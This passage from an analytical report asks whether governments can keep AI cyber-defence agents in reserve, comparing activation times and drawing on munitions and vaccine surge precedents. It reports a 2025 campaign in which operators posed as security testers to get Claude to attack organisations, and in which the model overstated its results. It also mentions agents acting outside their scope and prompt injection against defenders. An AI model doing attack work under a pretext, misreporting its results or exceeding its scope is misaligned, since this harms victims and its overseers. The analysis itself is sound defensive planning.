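Timing starts at the first visible sign of the attack, such as a strange login in a log file. Detection lasts until somebody recognises that sign as an attack, and the decision lasts until somebody with authority orders activation. Preparation time depends on how much the owner had already built. For a locked agent, preparation means fetching the weights, checking that nobody has altered them and starting enough copies. For a tool model, it includes the whole breakout time, which could be from a week to 450 days on the estimate above.

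Connection means giving the agent accounts, permissions and a map of the network, and possibly information it has never had. Zelikow and colleagues expect that work on countermeasures may need data only governments hold, including telemetry from their own systems, and that developers may have to fine-tune models on it. If the owner leaves that until the attack, the agent will need more preparation during the connection stage.

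The inequality leaves out the time the agent needs to do its job once connected, so a planner should add that time to the left-hand side. It also assumes that the steps happen one after another. If the owner starts loading the agent at the first alert, while officials are still deciding, loading and deciding together take only as long as the slower of the two.

Because $T_{\text{harm}}$ runs from the first visible sign of an attack, it is zero if the attacker stays hidden until the damage is done, and no reserve can pass the test. A visible attack can also be too fast for a reserve to activate in time. Iraq's crash nuclear programme failed a version of this test in 1991.

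### How standing defences buy time

Standing defences mostly slow an attack. Segmentation divides a network so that an intruder in one part has to break in again to reach the next. Tight limits on what each account can do have a similar effect. MeriTalk's *CISA Warns of Agentic AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Against Federal Agencies* reports that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) recommended both on 30 November 2026, after responding to numerous AI-run attacks on American public bodies and infrastructure.

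Monitoring doesn't slow the attacker, but it gives the defender more time to respond by revealing the attack earlier. A defender who sees the intruder arrive may have hours more than one who notices only when the data leaves. Decoys can also reveal an attack early. Help Net Security's *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* (2026) reports advice from Ireland's National Cyber Security Centre, which expects today's AI attack tools to stumble into decoys and tripwires because they favour speed over stealth. That advantage will last only as long as attackers continue to favour speed.

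Backups change how much damage counts as unacceptable. An organisation that can restore a wiped server by morning may be able to tolerate losing it overnight. But backups can't make stolen data secret again, so they lengthen $T_{\text{harm}}$ for sabotage but not for theft.

The threshold also differs between services within one organisation. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions took some online services down on 27 November because of a cyberattack, but pensions and benefits still arrived as normal, according to Daily Sabah's *Cyberattack on UK's pensions department 'enabled' by AI*. Losing online appointments for a week is a serious inconvenience, but missing a week of pension payments would be an emergency, so a planner needs a separate $T_{\text{harm}}$ for each service. The prime minister said the attack's speed and nature indicated AI tools, but this was not yet a forensic finding,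 according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears*.

### How fast AI-run attacks have moved

The most detailed timings come from a spying campaign in 2025. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the attackers, a group labelled GTG-1002 that Anthropic believes is sponsored by the Chinese state. The group used Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and broke into a handful. Its operators told Claude they worked for security firms and were testing defences. They split the attack into small technical tasks that each looked legitimate, and Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work.

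In one example, Claude took one to four hours to find a flaw, write an exploit, break in and look around, while the human operator spent two to ten minutes. In another, Claude took two to six hours to copy a database, sort the contents by value and leave a backdoor, while the operator spent five to 20 minutes.

Human operators approved the attackers' move from scanning to attack, the use of stolen credentials and the final choice of data to take. Waiting for approval delayed them by only minutes, presumably because the person approving was already at the keyboard and had little to lose from a mistake. Defenders are usually slower. Florian Roth of the security company Nextron Systems, quoted by Help Net Security, says that an alert can arrive in seconds while the decision to take a production system offline can still take an hour. A wrong decision could stop a hospital or a bank from working.

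After detecting the campaign, Anthropic took ten days to map its full extent, even though the attackers were using Anthropic's own product. It banned accounts as it found them instead of waiting until the mapping was finished. The owner of a reserve would probably have to act on partial knowledge too, because ten days is far longer than any single break-in took.

Claude also made mistakes that slowed the attackers down. It exaggerated its findings and sometimes claimed to have credentials that did not work, so the operators had to check its results. Anthropic considered this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. All these details come from Anthropic's own account and describe a model from 2025.

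More recent attacks seem faster. Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX* covers an FBI alert of 13 November 2026 about an open-source tool that links AI models to hacking software. According to the FBI, some intrusions using the tool went from initial targeting to privileged access in under three hours. A typical intrusion may take longer. The FBI also noted that the tool makes a lot of noise, which may set off alerts, but that defenders have little time to coordinate a response.

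Elastic, which sells security software, reports an even shorter time. In research that MeriTalk cites, it found that attackers used stolen credentials an average of eight minutes after the initial infection. That figure and the FBI's measure different parts of an attack, so averaging them would be misleading. Attackers can also hold stolen credentials, or even administrator access, for some time before they do serious damage.

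### Results from simulated networks

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, uses cyber ranges to measure attacks. One of these ranges, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a company network, from first reconnaissance to full takeover. AISI estimates that the attack would take people about 20 hours. This estimate measures the work involved rather than the time an AI model would need.

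In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed the attack in three of ten attempts, averaging 22 steps, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test*. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then completed it in two of ten. By May the scores had risen to six for Mythos Preview and three for GPT-5.5, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026). Mythos Preview had also completed three of ten attempts at Cooling Tower, a seven-step attack on an industrial control system that no model had previously solved. These tests were limited because the ranges had no active defenders and models were not penalized for setting off alerts, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

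AISI then spent five months building Zero Energy, a harder range with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. AISI expected it to resist every model released in 2026. On 1 December, AISI announced that two OpenAI models had solved it in every run they completed (12 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 for GPT-6 Astra). GPT-5.6 Sol, an older model, had failed every time. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives median times of 15.4 hours for GPT-6.2 Astra, at a cost of $168, and 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra, at $429. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

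These times are useful to a planner, but several features of the test make them hard to apply directly:

- The clock stopped when the model obtained one administrator's password hash, which is a scrambled form of the password. A real attacker would still have to use it to do damage.
- The range had automated protection on its machines, but no security staff and no AI responding to the intrusion.
- A configuration error let the models start with more access to internal systems than AISI had intended.
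- AISI had the models' safeguards switched off, so an ordinary customer could not simply repeat the attack.

Most of these suggest that a real attack would take longer. But AISI thinks the models can do more than it saw, and calls the findings "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). Better scaffolding or a person guiding the agent could make an attack faster.

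A separate evaluation, Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, gives defenders some reason to hope for early warning. It found that the model was much better than GPT-5.6 Sol at finding and exploiting flaws, scoring 100 per cent against 85, but barely better at evading detection, scoring 52 per cent against 51. Irregular also found that the model could not successfully attack fully hardened targets, which is hard to reconcile with Zero Energy unless the two evaluators mean different things by "hardened". Britain's National Cyber Security Centre says that the AISI result doesn't show a model could evade a capable security team, but that the newest models could perhaps compromise some British company networks unaided.

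### An intrusion that spreads in hours

Suppose an AI agent breaks into a ministry's network and immediately sets off an alert. It needs three hours to gain administrator access, roughly the FBI's figure, and two more to copy the main database, the shortest time Anthropic gives. The ministry considers the theft of the database unacceptable, so $T_{\text{harm}}$ is five hours. Once connected, a defending agent would need an hour to find the intruder and shut it out, which leaves four hours for activation.

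The table compares five arrangements, in hours. The one hour for the decision is Roth's figure, and the 168 hours to build an agent is the low estimate of a week. The other values are assumptions.

| Arrangement | Detect | Decide | Prepare | Connect | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running agent, free to act | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Running agent that must ask first | 0.1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.1 |
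| Locked agent, access arranged in advance | 0.25 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.25 |
| Locked agent, no access arranged | 0.25 | 1 | 2 | 24 | 27.25 |
| Agent still to be built from a tool model | 0.25 | 1 | 168 | 24 | 193.25 |

If the ministry has arranged access, the locked agent is ready with an hour and three-quarters to spare. Without that access, it is ready almost a day late, and connecting it causes nearly all the delay. A tool model would not work as a reserve here, even on the most optimistic estimate of how quickly someone could convert it.

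For a ministry that has arranged access, the decision is the longest step. The reserve fails if officials take more than two and three-quarter hours to decide. A duty officer with a phone can decide within that time, but a committee might not be able to at night. CISA advises organisations to name in advance the people authorised to contain an attack. Doing so could matter more to the owner of a locked agent than faster hardware.

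These results depend heavily on when the alert comes. If the intruder triggers no alert until it starts copying the database, the ministry has two hours in total, of which one is available for activation. The locked agent then fails under either arrangement, and the running agent that has to ask permission narrowly fails too. Better monitoring would allow both to succeed without any change to the agents.

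Officials have more time to decide when the network is well defended. Suppose an attack takes 15.4 hours, the median for GPT-6.2 Astra's runs on Zero Energy, with an alert at the start and unacceptable damage at the end. Officials could then spend about 13 hours deciding, or three if the attack matched the model's fastest run. Even the locked agent with no access arranged would have arrived in time at GPT-6 Astra's median of 42.6 hours, but it would be about 13 hours too late against GPT-6.2 Astra. The same reserve can therefore be adequate against one model and inadequate against the next.

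When attackers need only minutes, no reserve can protect the first machine they reach. Elastic's average for the use of stolen credentials is eight minutes, which is less time than deciding to activate the reserve takes. A reserve might still be in time to protect the rest of the network if segmentation delays the intruder long enough.

### Threats that build over weeks or months

Suppose instead that a patient intruder spends 90 days gaining access to a country's power companies before it can cause a national blackout. The first odd login appears on day zero, but analysts take 60 days to link it to others and recognise a campaign. Deciding to activate a defending agent takes three more days, and connecting it takes another two. The agent then needs ten days to clear the networks, so activation has to finish by day 80. All these numbers are assumptions.

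A locked agent that takes one day to prepare would be connected on day 66, and would still succeed if officials took 17 days to decide, two weeks longer than assumed. An agent built from a well-prepared tool model, which takes 41 days, would arrive too late, on day 106. If analysts recognised the campaign after 30 days, the same agent would be ready in time, on day 76. The outcome therefore depends on how soon analysts recognise the attack, and a government might gain more from sharing login records between companies than from advancing its AI to a later stage of construction. But an agent built from an unprepared tool model, which takes 99 days by the middle estimate, would be late even if analysts recognised the attack on the first day.

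Many campaigns consist of quick attacks on a long list of victims, so the damage accumulates throughout the campaign. The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks* cites the security vendor CrowdStrike's claim that a Chinese group breached about 140 targets in 11 days. iAfrica's *FBI Warns AI Hacking Tool ARTEX Is Powering Fast, Automated Cyberattacks Worldwide* attributes different numbers to CrowdStrike: more than 200 organisations targeted and at least nine compromised. Either way, a reserve that took five days to activate would have been too late for the early victims. If the attacks came at a steady rate and the reserve stopped them completely once active, it would still have spared a little over half of the targets. For this kind of threat, the inequality should apply to the damage still to come.

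An engineered disease spreads without waiting for an operator. If infections double every $d$ days, the time for them to grow from $N_0$ at the first visible sign to an unacceptable number $N_1$ is

$$T_{\text{harm}} = d\,\log_2\!\left(\frac{N_1}{N_0}\right).$$

Assume that doctors first see something unusual when 100 people are infected, and that a million infections are unacceptable. With a doubling time of five days, $T_{\text{harm}}$ is about 66 days. Assume also that detection takes 14 days, and that laboratory work, trials, manufacture and the first mass vaccinations take another 130. Even if an AI agent was already running and started work as soon as doctors recognised the disease, the response would take 144 days in total. Infections would therefore pass a million whether the agent was deployed or held in reserve.

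If protective equipment, better ventilation and quick isolation of patients stretched the doubling time to 15 days, $T_{\text{harm}}$ would rise to 199 days. The running agent would easily finish in time. A locked agent would too, taking 150 days, including three to decide, one to prepare and two to connect. Even an agent built in 41 days from a prepared tool model would finish in time, at 190 days, but one built from an unprepared model would take 248 days and be too late. These calculations probably overstate the importance of fast activation, because scientists would start work without waiting for an agent and could put questions to the tool model on the first day.

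Physical work is therefore the longest delay in the disease example, and slowing the spread does more than having an AI agent ready. Zelikow and colleagues judged in 2024 that the United States remained poorly prepared for biological dangers despite the COVID-19 pandemic. If that is still true, a faster AI reserve would remove one of the smaller delays. But once a response depends on activating the AI, hesitating for a week multiplies infections by more than two and a half if they double every five days.

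### Sorting defensive tasks by how long they can wait

Cyber defence involves tasks with different deadlines, so a government doesn't have to make the same choice for all of them. The table below sorts these tasks based on the examples above, but a defender with an unusually fast or slow network could move some of them to different rows.

| Readiness needed | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Running all the time | Patching, backups, collecting logs, monitoring, sorting alerts, isolating a single machine or account |
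| A finished agent under lock | Searching a whole network for a known intruder, replacing stolen credentials everywhere, writing emergency fixes for many systems, restoring services on a large scale |
| An agent still to be built | Reconstructing an attack from saved records, tracing its root cause, replacing old systems, countering a new kind of slow campaign |

The top row lists tasks where an attacker can succeed in minutes or hours. Most of them don't need the most capable AI. A fixed rule can cut off a machine that suddenly starts copying thousands of files, though it will cause some false alarms. Patching is harder, because the National Cyber Security Centre now advises fixing vulnerabilities within hours instead of days, and large organisations may need ordinary AI agents to keep up.

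Some tasks also need to be split across rows. Investigators can study an attack weeks later, but only if somebody saved the evidence while it was happening, so preserving evidence belongs in the top row. If officials need to know who attacked before they can activate the reserve, part of the investigation is urgent too.

*A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (Lazer, Aryal and colleagues, 2026) reports an argument by Oesch and colleagues that each defensive agent should be limited to a single stage of defence or a narrow part of it. This reduces the number of actions an agent can take and makes it easier to train. With agents divided this way, the owner could run one that sorts alerts and hold in reserve the one that can change passwords across the whole network.

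In *A Survey on Agentic Security*, Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues (2025) reviewed 274 papers and classified 47 offensive and 35 defensive systems by how much they do without human approval. Of the offensive systems, 39 plan and carry out whole tasks with little or no human involvement, compared with five of the defensive systems. The other 30 defensive systems (85.7 per cent) keep some form of human approval, as do 17.0 per cent of the offensive ones. Shahriar and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to developers' caution about explaining actions and disrupting operations, and do not think the defensive systems are less capable.

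The survey also counts 27 papers on detection and 19 on repair, but only six on responding to an attack in progress. It explains that fully autonomous response is uncommon because quarantining a machine or cutting a network connection can disrupt an organisation's work. These are counts of research designs, and the offensive agents mostly ran in test environments where a mistake harmed nobody. The counts are therefore weak evidence of how many agents of either kind operate on real networks, though a study of working security teams cited in the survey also found that language models mostly assisted people.

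This weakens the claim that deploying an agent solves the problem of speed. A running agent that has to ask permission still waits for a decision. In the ministry example, it was only about an hour faster than a locked agent with access arranged in advance. If most defensive agents will need approval for their most drastic actions, keeping them running saves less time than it appears to. A running agent can still detect an attack sooner. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) notes that Hugging Face used its own AI to detect and stop the July intrusion. An owner could keep that benefit by running one agent to detect attacks and keeping a separate agent locked until a response is needed.

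The middle row depends on abilities that agents may not yet have. Shahriar and colleagues describe a benchmark in which leading models failed badly at finding malicious events in raw Windows logs without hints, and another in which the best repair agents rarely produced fixes that were both secure and working. Newer models may do better, but an owner shouldn't assume that a model can do these tasks in an hour until somebody has tested it on them.

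### The first connection to a live network

The most practical objection to a locked agent is that it will encounter the real network for the first time during an attack. Real networks contain forgotten machines, undocumented connections and staff who ignore the rules. Zero Energy, a small network with no real users or cloud services, had none of these, and AISI acknowledges that such networks are now unusual. An agent trained on a range without these complications could waste its first hours on things the local administrators have known about for years, or shut down something essential because it looked suspicious.

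Debbie Gordon, chief executive of the training company Cloud Range, argues that "a successful test is not the same thing as proven readiness". In Help Net Security's *Cloud Range lets SOCs benchmark AI agents against human defenders* (2026), she points out that an agent can achieve its objective by a route nobody intended. Her company sells test ranges, so she has an interest in more testing, but AISI saw the same problem when some agents acted outside their scope in a 122-run comparison of an existing range with a new one.

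The first connection is even more dangerous during an attack, because the intruder is already inside the network. Defensive agents read logs, files and messages, and the intruder can write instructions into any of these, a technique called prompt injection. Shahriar and colleagues cite an experiment in which one form of it compromised 31 of 36 real applications built on language models, and they conclude that most attacks on agents succeed without any knowledge of the agents' inner workings. An intruder who expected the reserve could plant instructions before it was connected. If the agent had wide permissions and obeyed, it would do more damage than the intruder could have done alone.

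Preparation can reduce these risks a good deal. The owner can keep an up-to-date replica of the network where the agent can practise, including against an opponent who plants false instructions. One research system in the survey tries each change on a sandboxed copy before making it on the real network, which would suit a reserve with a few hours to spare. The agent could also start with read-only permission and gain permission to make changes as operators see that it understands the network. Operators would need a separate way to connect it and shut it off, because an intruder with administrator access might control the usual one.

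Arranging access in advance creates a security risk, because a dormant account with power over the whole network is a valuable target for attackers. Roth wants organisations to justify every long-lived credential and remove those they don't need, and the reserve's account would be hard to justify when there is no attack. It might be better to store the procedure and the approvals, and create short-lived credentials only when the reserve is activated. This adds a few minutes to the connection time, a delay the ministry in the example could accept.

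A replica can't reproduce everything on the live network, so the owner will also want to connect the agent to part of that network from time to time. Each of these exercises is a brief deployment. It reveals faults that no replica would show, but it carries some of the risk that the owner held the agent in reserve to avoid, and rivals who notice it may doubt that the agent is really in reserve. The owner can limit the exercise to a few unimportant systems and have people ready to stop it.

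During each exercise, somebody should time detection, decision, preparation and connection separately, without warning the people involved. If the minister knows about a drill and is waiting by the phone, the drill won't measure how long it takes to reach them, which is the delay most likely to matter. Live drills also produce evidence slowly, because showing 80 per cent reliability requires 14 successes in a row. At one drill a quarter, that would take three and a half years, and the owner would probably have replaced the model by then.

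## Keeping a reserve in working order: vaccines and munitions as precedents

A locked agent that passes a drill this spring may fail the same drill in two years, even if nobody has touched it. By then some of the engineers will have left, the networks it defends will have changed, and somebody in the finance ministry will have questioned the cost of renting idle chips. Governments have had similar trouble for decades with surge capacity in factories, the ability to raise output quickly for a limited time. In emergencies, they have often had less of it than they thought.

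A warm production line runs continuously at well below its full rate, while a cold line stands idle, with its machines in storage and its workers in other jobs. The cold line is much cheaper to keep, but the warm one preserves things that are hard to restore quickly, such as a design known to work, workers with recent experience and suppliers who still make the parts. Regular use also exposes faults while there is time to fix them. Keeping a line warm requires steady payment, because a company that gets an order once a decade will sensibly use the space for something else.

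### Four weapons and the orders placed before the war

*Ukraine, the U.S. Defense Industrial Base, and the Elusive Crisis-Era Munitions Production* (Loidolt, 2025) compares four guided weapons that the US Army manages and the United States sent to Ukraine: the Stinger shoulder-fired anti-aircraft missile, the Javelin anti-tank missile, the GMLRS guided rocket and the PAC-3 MSE interceptor for the Patriot air defence system.

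| Weapon | Orders before the 2022 invasion | Production from 2022 to 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Stinger | No US order for 18 years | Stagnated; missiles ordered in May 2022 not due until at least mid-2026 |
| Javelin | Line only minimally active | Up 14 per cent |
| GMLRS | More than 26,000 rockets from 2017 to 2021 | Up 40 per cent |
| PAC-3 MSE | More than 1,000 from 2015 to 2021, plus a factory expansion begun in 2019 | Up more than 100 per cent |

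Loidolt attributes the differences to earlier orders. Because the Army had been buying GMLRS rockets regularly, its managers could see that certain guidance chips would go out of production and buy a lifetime supply. By 2021 the manufacturer was also building up a second supplier of rocket motors. Complexity doesn't explain the differences, since the PAC-3 MSE is one of the most advanced weapons on the list. Slow contracting doesn't either, since the Pentagon ordered replacement Stingers within 20 days of receiving the money.

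Four weapons are a small sample, and Loidolt acknowledges that they are not perfectly comparable. The maker of the PAC-3 MSE had planned before the invasion to reach 500 missiles a year, so part of its production increase would have happened anyway. Still, the Stinger is a detailed example of what goes wrong on a cold production line.

Raytheon, which makes the Stinger missile, brought back retired engineers in their 70s to teach new employees how to build it, according to Defense One's *Raytheon Calls in Retirees to Help Restart Stinger Missile Production* (2023). Staff fetched test equipment from warehouses and cleaned off the spider webs. Engineers had to redesign circuit cards because some of the electronics were obsolete. Workers still fitted the nose cone by hand, because automating the job would have meant redesigning the seeker and certifying the weapon again. Raytheon's president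 expected the first missiles after about 30 months.

He also said that the Stinger had been out of production for 20 years, which was not quite true. Selinger, in *Stinger missile production to rise 50% by 2025, US Army says*, reports an Army forecast of 60 missiles a month, 50 per cent above the rate at the time, so the line must already have been making about 40. Loidolt explains that Raytheon had started and stopped the line seven times for foreign customers, who often supplied the rare old parts themselves. These occasional orders kept the missile in intermittent production but gave no one much reason to replace those parts or train successors. In July 2026 Raytheon announced a plan to double output with European partners, but gave no monthly rate (Raytheon, 2026).

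The Pentagon had found the general problem 40 years earlier, when it tested its mobilisation plans in a 1982 exercise called Proud Saber 83. It concluded that a six-month surge would add almost nothing to production, because some parts took too long to make, specialised equipment was scarce and key components had only one supplier. Loidolt lists much the same obstacles today, and drills help only if somebody then pays to fix the problems they reveal.

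### A warm line that still fell short

The 155 mm artillery shell is much simpler than any of these weapons. The United States was making 14,500 a month when the war began, according to Defense One's *Army expects to make more than a million artillery shells next year* (2025). The Pentagon aimed for 100,000 a month by October 2025.

US output of 155mm shells passed 28,000 a month in 2023, and *US Army is close to producing 80,000 155mm shells per month* (Shephard Media) quoted a forecast of 70,000 to 80,000 by the end of the following year. Output levelled off at 40,000. In July 2025, *Army's 155mm production rate stalls* (Minadeo, 2025) reported that the rate had not moved for nearly a year and that the Army had put back its target to mid-2026. *New $500M Artillery Shell Plant Failed To Produce Any 155mm Parts* (Altman, 2026) quoted the Pentagon inspector general's figure of 36,000 for March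 2026, though the apparent fall may only reflect a different way of counting. Either way, output had risen about two and a half times in four years, and the Army spent $4.5 billion on making the shells over most of that period, according to Vandiver (2026).

The Army was 64,000 shells a month short. A new plant in Mesquite, Texas, has received much of the blame but explains less than half of the shortfall. It should have supplied metal bodies for 30,000 shells a month and had not made any that met the specification. The inspector general calculated that the three other metal-parts plants could support 71,000 shells a month, about twice what the Army was getting from them.

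Mesquite is nevertheless a useful warning about unproven methods. General Dynamics, the contractor, could have copied the Korean War-era process it already used in Scranton, Pennsylvania. It proposed Turkish machinery instead because a production line was immediately available. That line had been designed for an older shell made of different steel. ProPublica found that the Army ordered three such lines without first requiring proof that the equipment could make the newer shell. According to former workers, the shells displayed at the May 2024 opening ceremony came from elsewhere. The project has cost $533 million. General Dynamics disputes ProPublica's account.

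### Moderna's vaccine and the 100 Days Mission

Vaccine makers can keep a production method ready without knowing which vaccine they will need. Such a method, called a vaccine platform, reuses most of the recipe from one vaccine to the next. With messenger RNA, developers change the genetic instructions for each new virus and keep the production process largely the same. This saved Moderna a lot of time in developing its COVID-19 vaccine.

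Chinese scientists published the genetic sequence of the COVID-19 virus on 11 January 2020. Moderna and the US National Institutes of Health settled on a vaccine design two days later, and Moderna finished the first batch for human trials on 7 February. The first volunteer received a dose on 16 March, 65 days after the sequence was published. US regulators authorised emergency use on 18 December, 342 days after publication.

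The platform greatly shortened design and the first small-scale production. Years of earlier research on related coronaviruses also helped, because scientists already knew which protein to target and how to hold it in the right shape. But four-fifths of the time to authorisation came after the first injection. The main trial enrolled about 30,000 people, who needed two doses four weeks apart. Researchers then had to wait for enough of them to catch the disease, and they also had to watch for side effects. If Moderna had produced its first batch on the day the sequence appeared, and every later step had taken just as long, authorisation would still have come on about day 315.

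The 100 Days Mission aims to cut the whole process to 100 days. It covers vaccines, tests and treatments. CEPI, an international coalition that funds vaccines against epidemic diseases, leads the vaccine work. It plans to prepare networks of laboratories, manufacturers, researchers and regulators, use them for both routine and emergency production, and test them with drills and simulations. CEPI scheduled a tabletop exercise in Seoul for 5 February 2026.

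Progress has been poor in the areas that depend on steady funding. The International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat (IPPS), which monitors the mission, reported in its *100 Days Mission 5th Implementation Report Visual Summary* (2026) that research funding had fallen for most diseases and types of product. Most candidate products had not got beyond the first phase of human trials. IPPS also says that budget cuts and the closure of major US programmes disrupted development and showed how few funders the mission relies on. In *Pandemic preparedness slipping just as global risks grow*, IPPS reports more progress on messenger RNA and other platforms, and on manufacturing in Africa. The secretariat's mandate ends in 2027.

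### The standby plant in Baltimore

In 2012 the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) set up three centres that would develop medical products in normal times and produce vaccines in a pandemic. One was run by Emergent BioSolutions, whose Baltimore plant was to deliver 50 million doses of influenza vaccine within four months of a pandemic starting, with the first doses after 12 weeks (HHS, 2012). According to *National Preparedness* (2014), a report by Congress's audit office, GAO, the contracts for the centres and a packaging network came to nearly $440 million over two years.

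When COVID-19 arrived, HHS gave Emergent a $628 million contract to support production of the Johnson & Johnson and AstraZeneca vaccines. The contract required Emergent to "maintain the reserved capacities in a state of readiness". But a month earlier, federal inspectors had found that employees lacked training for their particular tasks and that the plant did too little to prevent contamination or mix-ups. Two House committees later investigated. *The Coronavirus Vaccine Manufacturing Failures of Emergent BioSolutions* (Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis, 2022) quotes the executive in charge of manufacturing, who had been warning his superiors for a few years and wrote in June 2020 that "room to improve" was "a huge understatement".

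Production began in late July 2020 anyway. Most of the temporary staff had little or no pharmaceutical experience. That autumn, Emergent lost seven batches of the AstraZeneca vaccine to microbial contamination, which AstraZeneca's team blamed partly on poor cleaning. In March 2021 Emergent notified HHS that it had cross-contaminated the two vaccines, spoiling millions of doses. Officials stopped production for three months. The Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis (2022) found that 525 million doses were eventually lost, although regulators released more than 180 million others. HHS paid $330 million before ending the contract.

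In response to the investigation, Emergent said regulators had visited its sites dozens of times, Good Morning America reported. But the visits did not get the plant working properly. Just before one of them, employees removed tags that marked batches with possible quality problems, and a consultant wrote that they did this to avoid drawing the inspectors' attention.

Emergent's plant had the buildings, the equipment and a contractual duty to be ready, but it lacked recent experience of commercial production at this scale. The vaccines it had to make were also not the influenza vaccine in its original plan. The funding arrangements may have contributed. HHS's *Centers for Innovation in Advanced Development and Manufacturing* (2012) lists "warm base maintenance" at a sister centre run by Novartis as an option the government could buy each year. If HHS treated Emergent's plant the same way,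 nobody had guaranteed to pay for regular practice.

### Paying factories to stay warm

The European Union has tried to avoid this for vaccines with a scheme called EU FAB, which it describes as "ever-warm". Companies own the plants and keep them running, while the European Commission pays to reserve capacity and gets priority in a crisis, according to HERA (2022), the Commission's health emergency authority. Between crises the plants do their usual work.

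The European Commission originally wanted capacity for 700 million doses a year, Agence Europe reported. In June 2023, the EU agency HaDEA signed contracts with four companies that secured 325 million (HaDEA, 2023). The budget was €160 million a year. If the Commission spends all of it, readiness costs about €0.49 a year for each dose of annual capacity, excluding the price of the vaccines. No pandemic has yet tested the network, so its real activation time is unknown.

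For shells, the EU has mostly paid for expansion. EUbusiness' *EUR 500m for ammunition production to strengthen EU's defence capabilities* (2024) reports that the EU allocated €500 million in 2024 to raise capacity to two million shells a year by the end of 2025. The law behind the programme expired in June 2025. EU production in 2022 was only 300,000 to 400,000 shells, according to the European Court of Auditors' *EU defence policy in the spotlight* (2026), a review rather than a full audit. The auditors also record that member states delivered a promised million rounds to Ukraine in November 2024, eight months late. That total is weak evidence of how fast the factories could produce shells, because it included missiles and rounds from existing stocks.

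### What an AI reserve would have to keep warm

AI reserves have no comparable record, so these lessons apply only by analogy. Ward-Jackson and McBride treat AI latency as a form of surge capacity. A reserve of autonomous agents needs computing power, practised staff and access to the networks it will defend.

Chips are the easiest of these to share. A government can let researchers or companies use them in normal times and keep the right to take them back, much as EU FAB does with vaccine plants. The contract should state how many chips the provider must free, how quickly, and which customers lose their place. It should also let the government call the chips in without warning, to test whether the promised time is realistic. A second provider is worth having. One study that Loidolt cites found that 98 per cent of the critical lower-tier components in 35 munitions came from a single source.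 An attacker who knew that a reserve depended on one data centre would have an obvious target.

The government also needs agreements with the organisations it may have to defend that cover what the agent may read and change, who can stop it, and who pays if it shuts down something important. In the earlier example of an attack on a ministry, arranging access in advance made the locked agent ready 25 hours sooner. The American missile contracts went through quickly and the missiles still took years, but for software, getting an agreement signed could easily cause the longest delay.

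More than a few staff need recent experience of operating agents, because specialists change jobs. Engineers could take turns spending part of the year running ordinary agents with the same chips and monitoring tools as the reserve.

Drills should use the real chips and real operators. A tabletop exercise can show whether officials know whom to call, but it would not have found the mould at Emergent's vaccine plant in Baltimore. Outsiders should choose the test tasks, mark the results and arrive unannounced, because Emergent's staff hid signs of quality problems before an inspection.

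### An outline of the cost

Suppose a government already has a finished agent in secure storage, wants to be able to defend 20 public bodies with it, and needs 3,000 chips in an emergency. The table compares the annual costs, in millions of dollars, of a reserve that has its own idle chips and full-time staff and one that shares both with everyday work. Every input is an assumption, including the price of $2 per chip-hour used earlier for training.

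| Item | Separate | Shared | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips on call | 52.6 | 5.3 | Full rent all year, or a 10 per cent fee for the right to recall them |
| Staff | 10.0 | 2.5 | 40 people at $250,000 each, full time or for a quarter of their time |
| Replica network | 3.0 | 3.0 | Upkeep only |
| Computing for drills | 0 | 1.7 | Four drills of three days with all the chips |
| Access arrangements | 2.0 | 2.0 | $100,000 for each of the 20 bodies |
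| Outside testing | 2.0 | 2.0 | Independent testers and their equipment |
| **Total** | **69.6** | **16.5** | |

Sharing cuts the cost by about three-quarters, and nearly all of the saving comes from not renting idle chips. If chips cost half as much, the separate reserve would still cost more than three times as much as the shared one. The table leaves out the cost of building the agent and replacing it as it ages. In a real emergency, the shared reserve would also cost about $144,000 a day for the chips it used.

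This saving delays activation. In the ministry example, the owner had four hours to activate the agent and needed two and a quarter. If other users took two hours to save their work and leave, the reserve would be a quarter of an hour late. The provider could prevent this by starting to clear the chips as soon as staff recognised the attack, while officials were still deciding. Another solution is to keep 100 chips permanently free, for about $1.8 million a year, so that a few copies can start work while the rest are loading. Armies use stockpiles in the same way, to last until factories can produce enough.

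### Copies are cheap, but trust is slow

The industrial analogy is weakest on production. Raytheon has to build every Stinger and find suppliers for parts such as rocket motors, whereas the owner of one working agent can make as many copies as the available chips can run. A simple mathematical check can also confirm that each copy is identical to the original, and Emergent had no equivalent for its vaccine batches. But if the original has a fault, every copy has it, and an opponent who discovers it can exploit it everywhere at once.

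Moderna's experience is a closer precedent, because making the first batch was quick and proving that the vaccine worked was slow. An AI developer can test faster, since it can run thousands of tests at once without waiting for volunteers to fall ill. However, Moderna tested its vaccine against the real virus, while a locked agent mostly faces intruders invented by its testers on a replica of the network, so a good result is weaker evidence that the agent will work.

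The agent also has to fit each place where it works. The Mesquite machinery had reportedly made an older shell elsewhere, and it failed when General Dynamics adapted it to a newer one. An agent that has defended one ministry well could fail similarly at a power company with different equipment and rules. The people who run the power company must also be willing to give the agent control during an emergency, and they are unlikely to do so if they have never seen it work, even if an agreement requires it.

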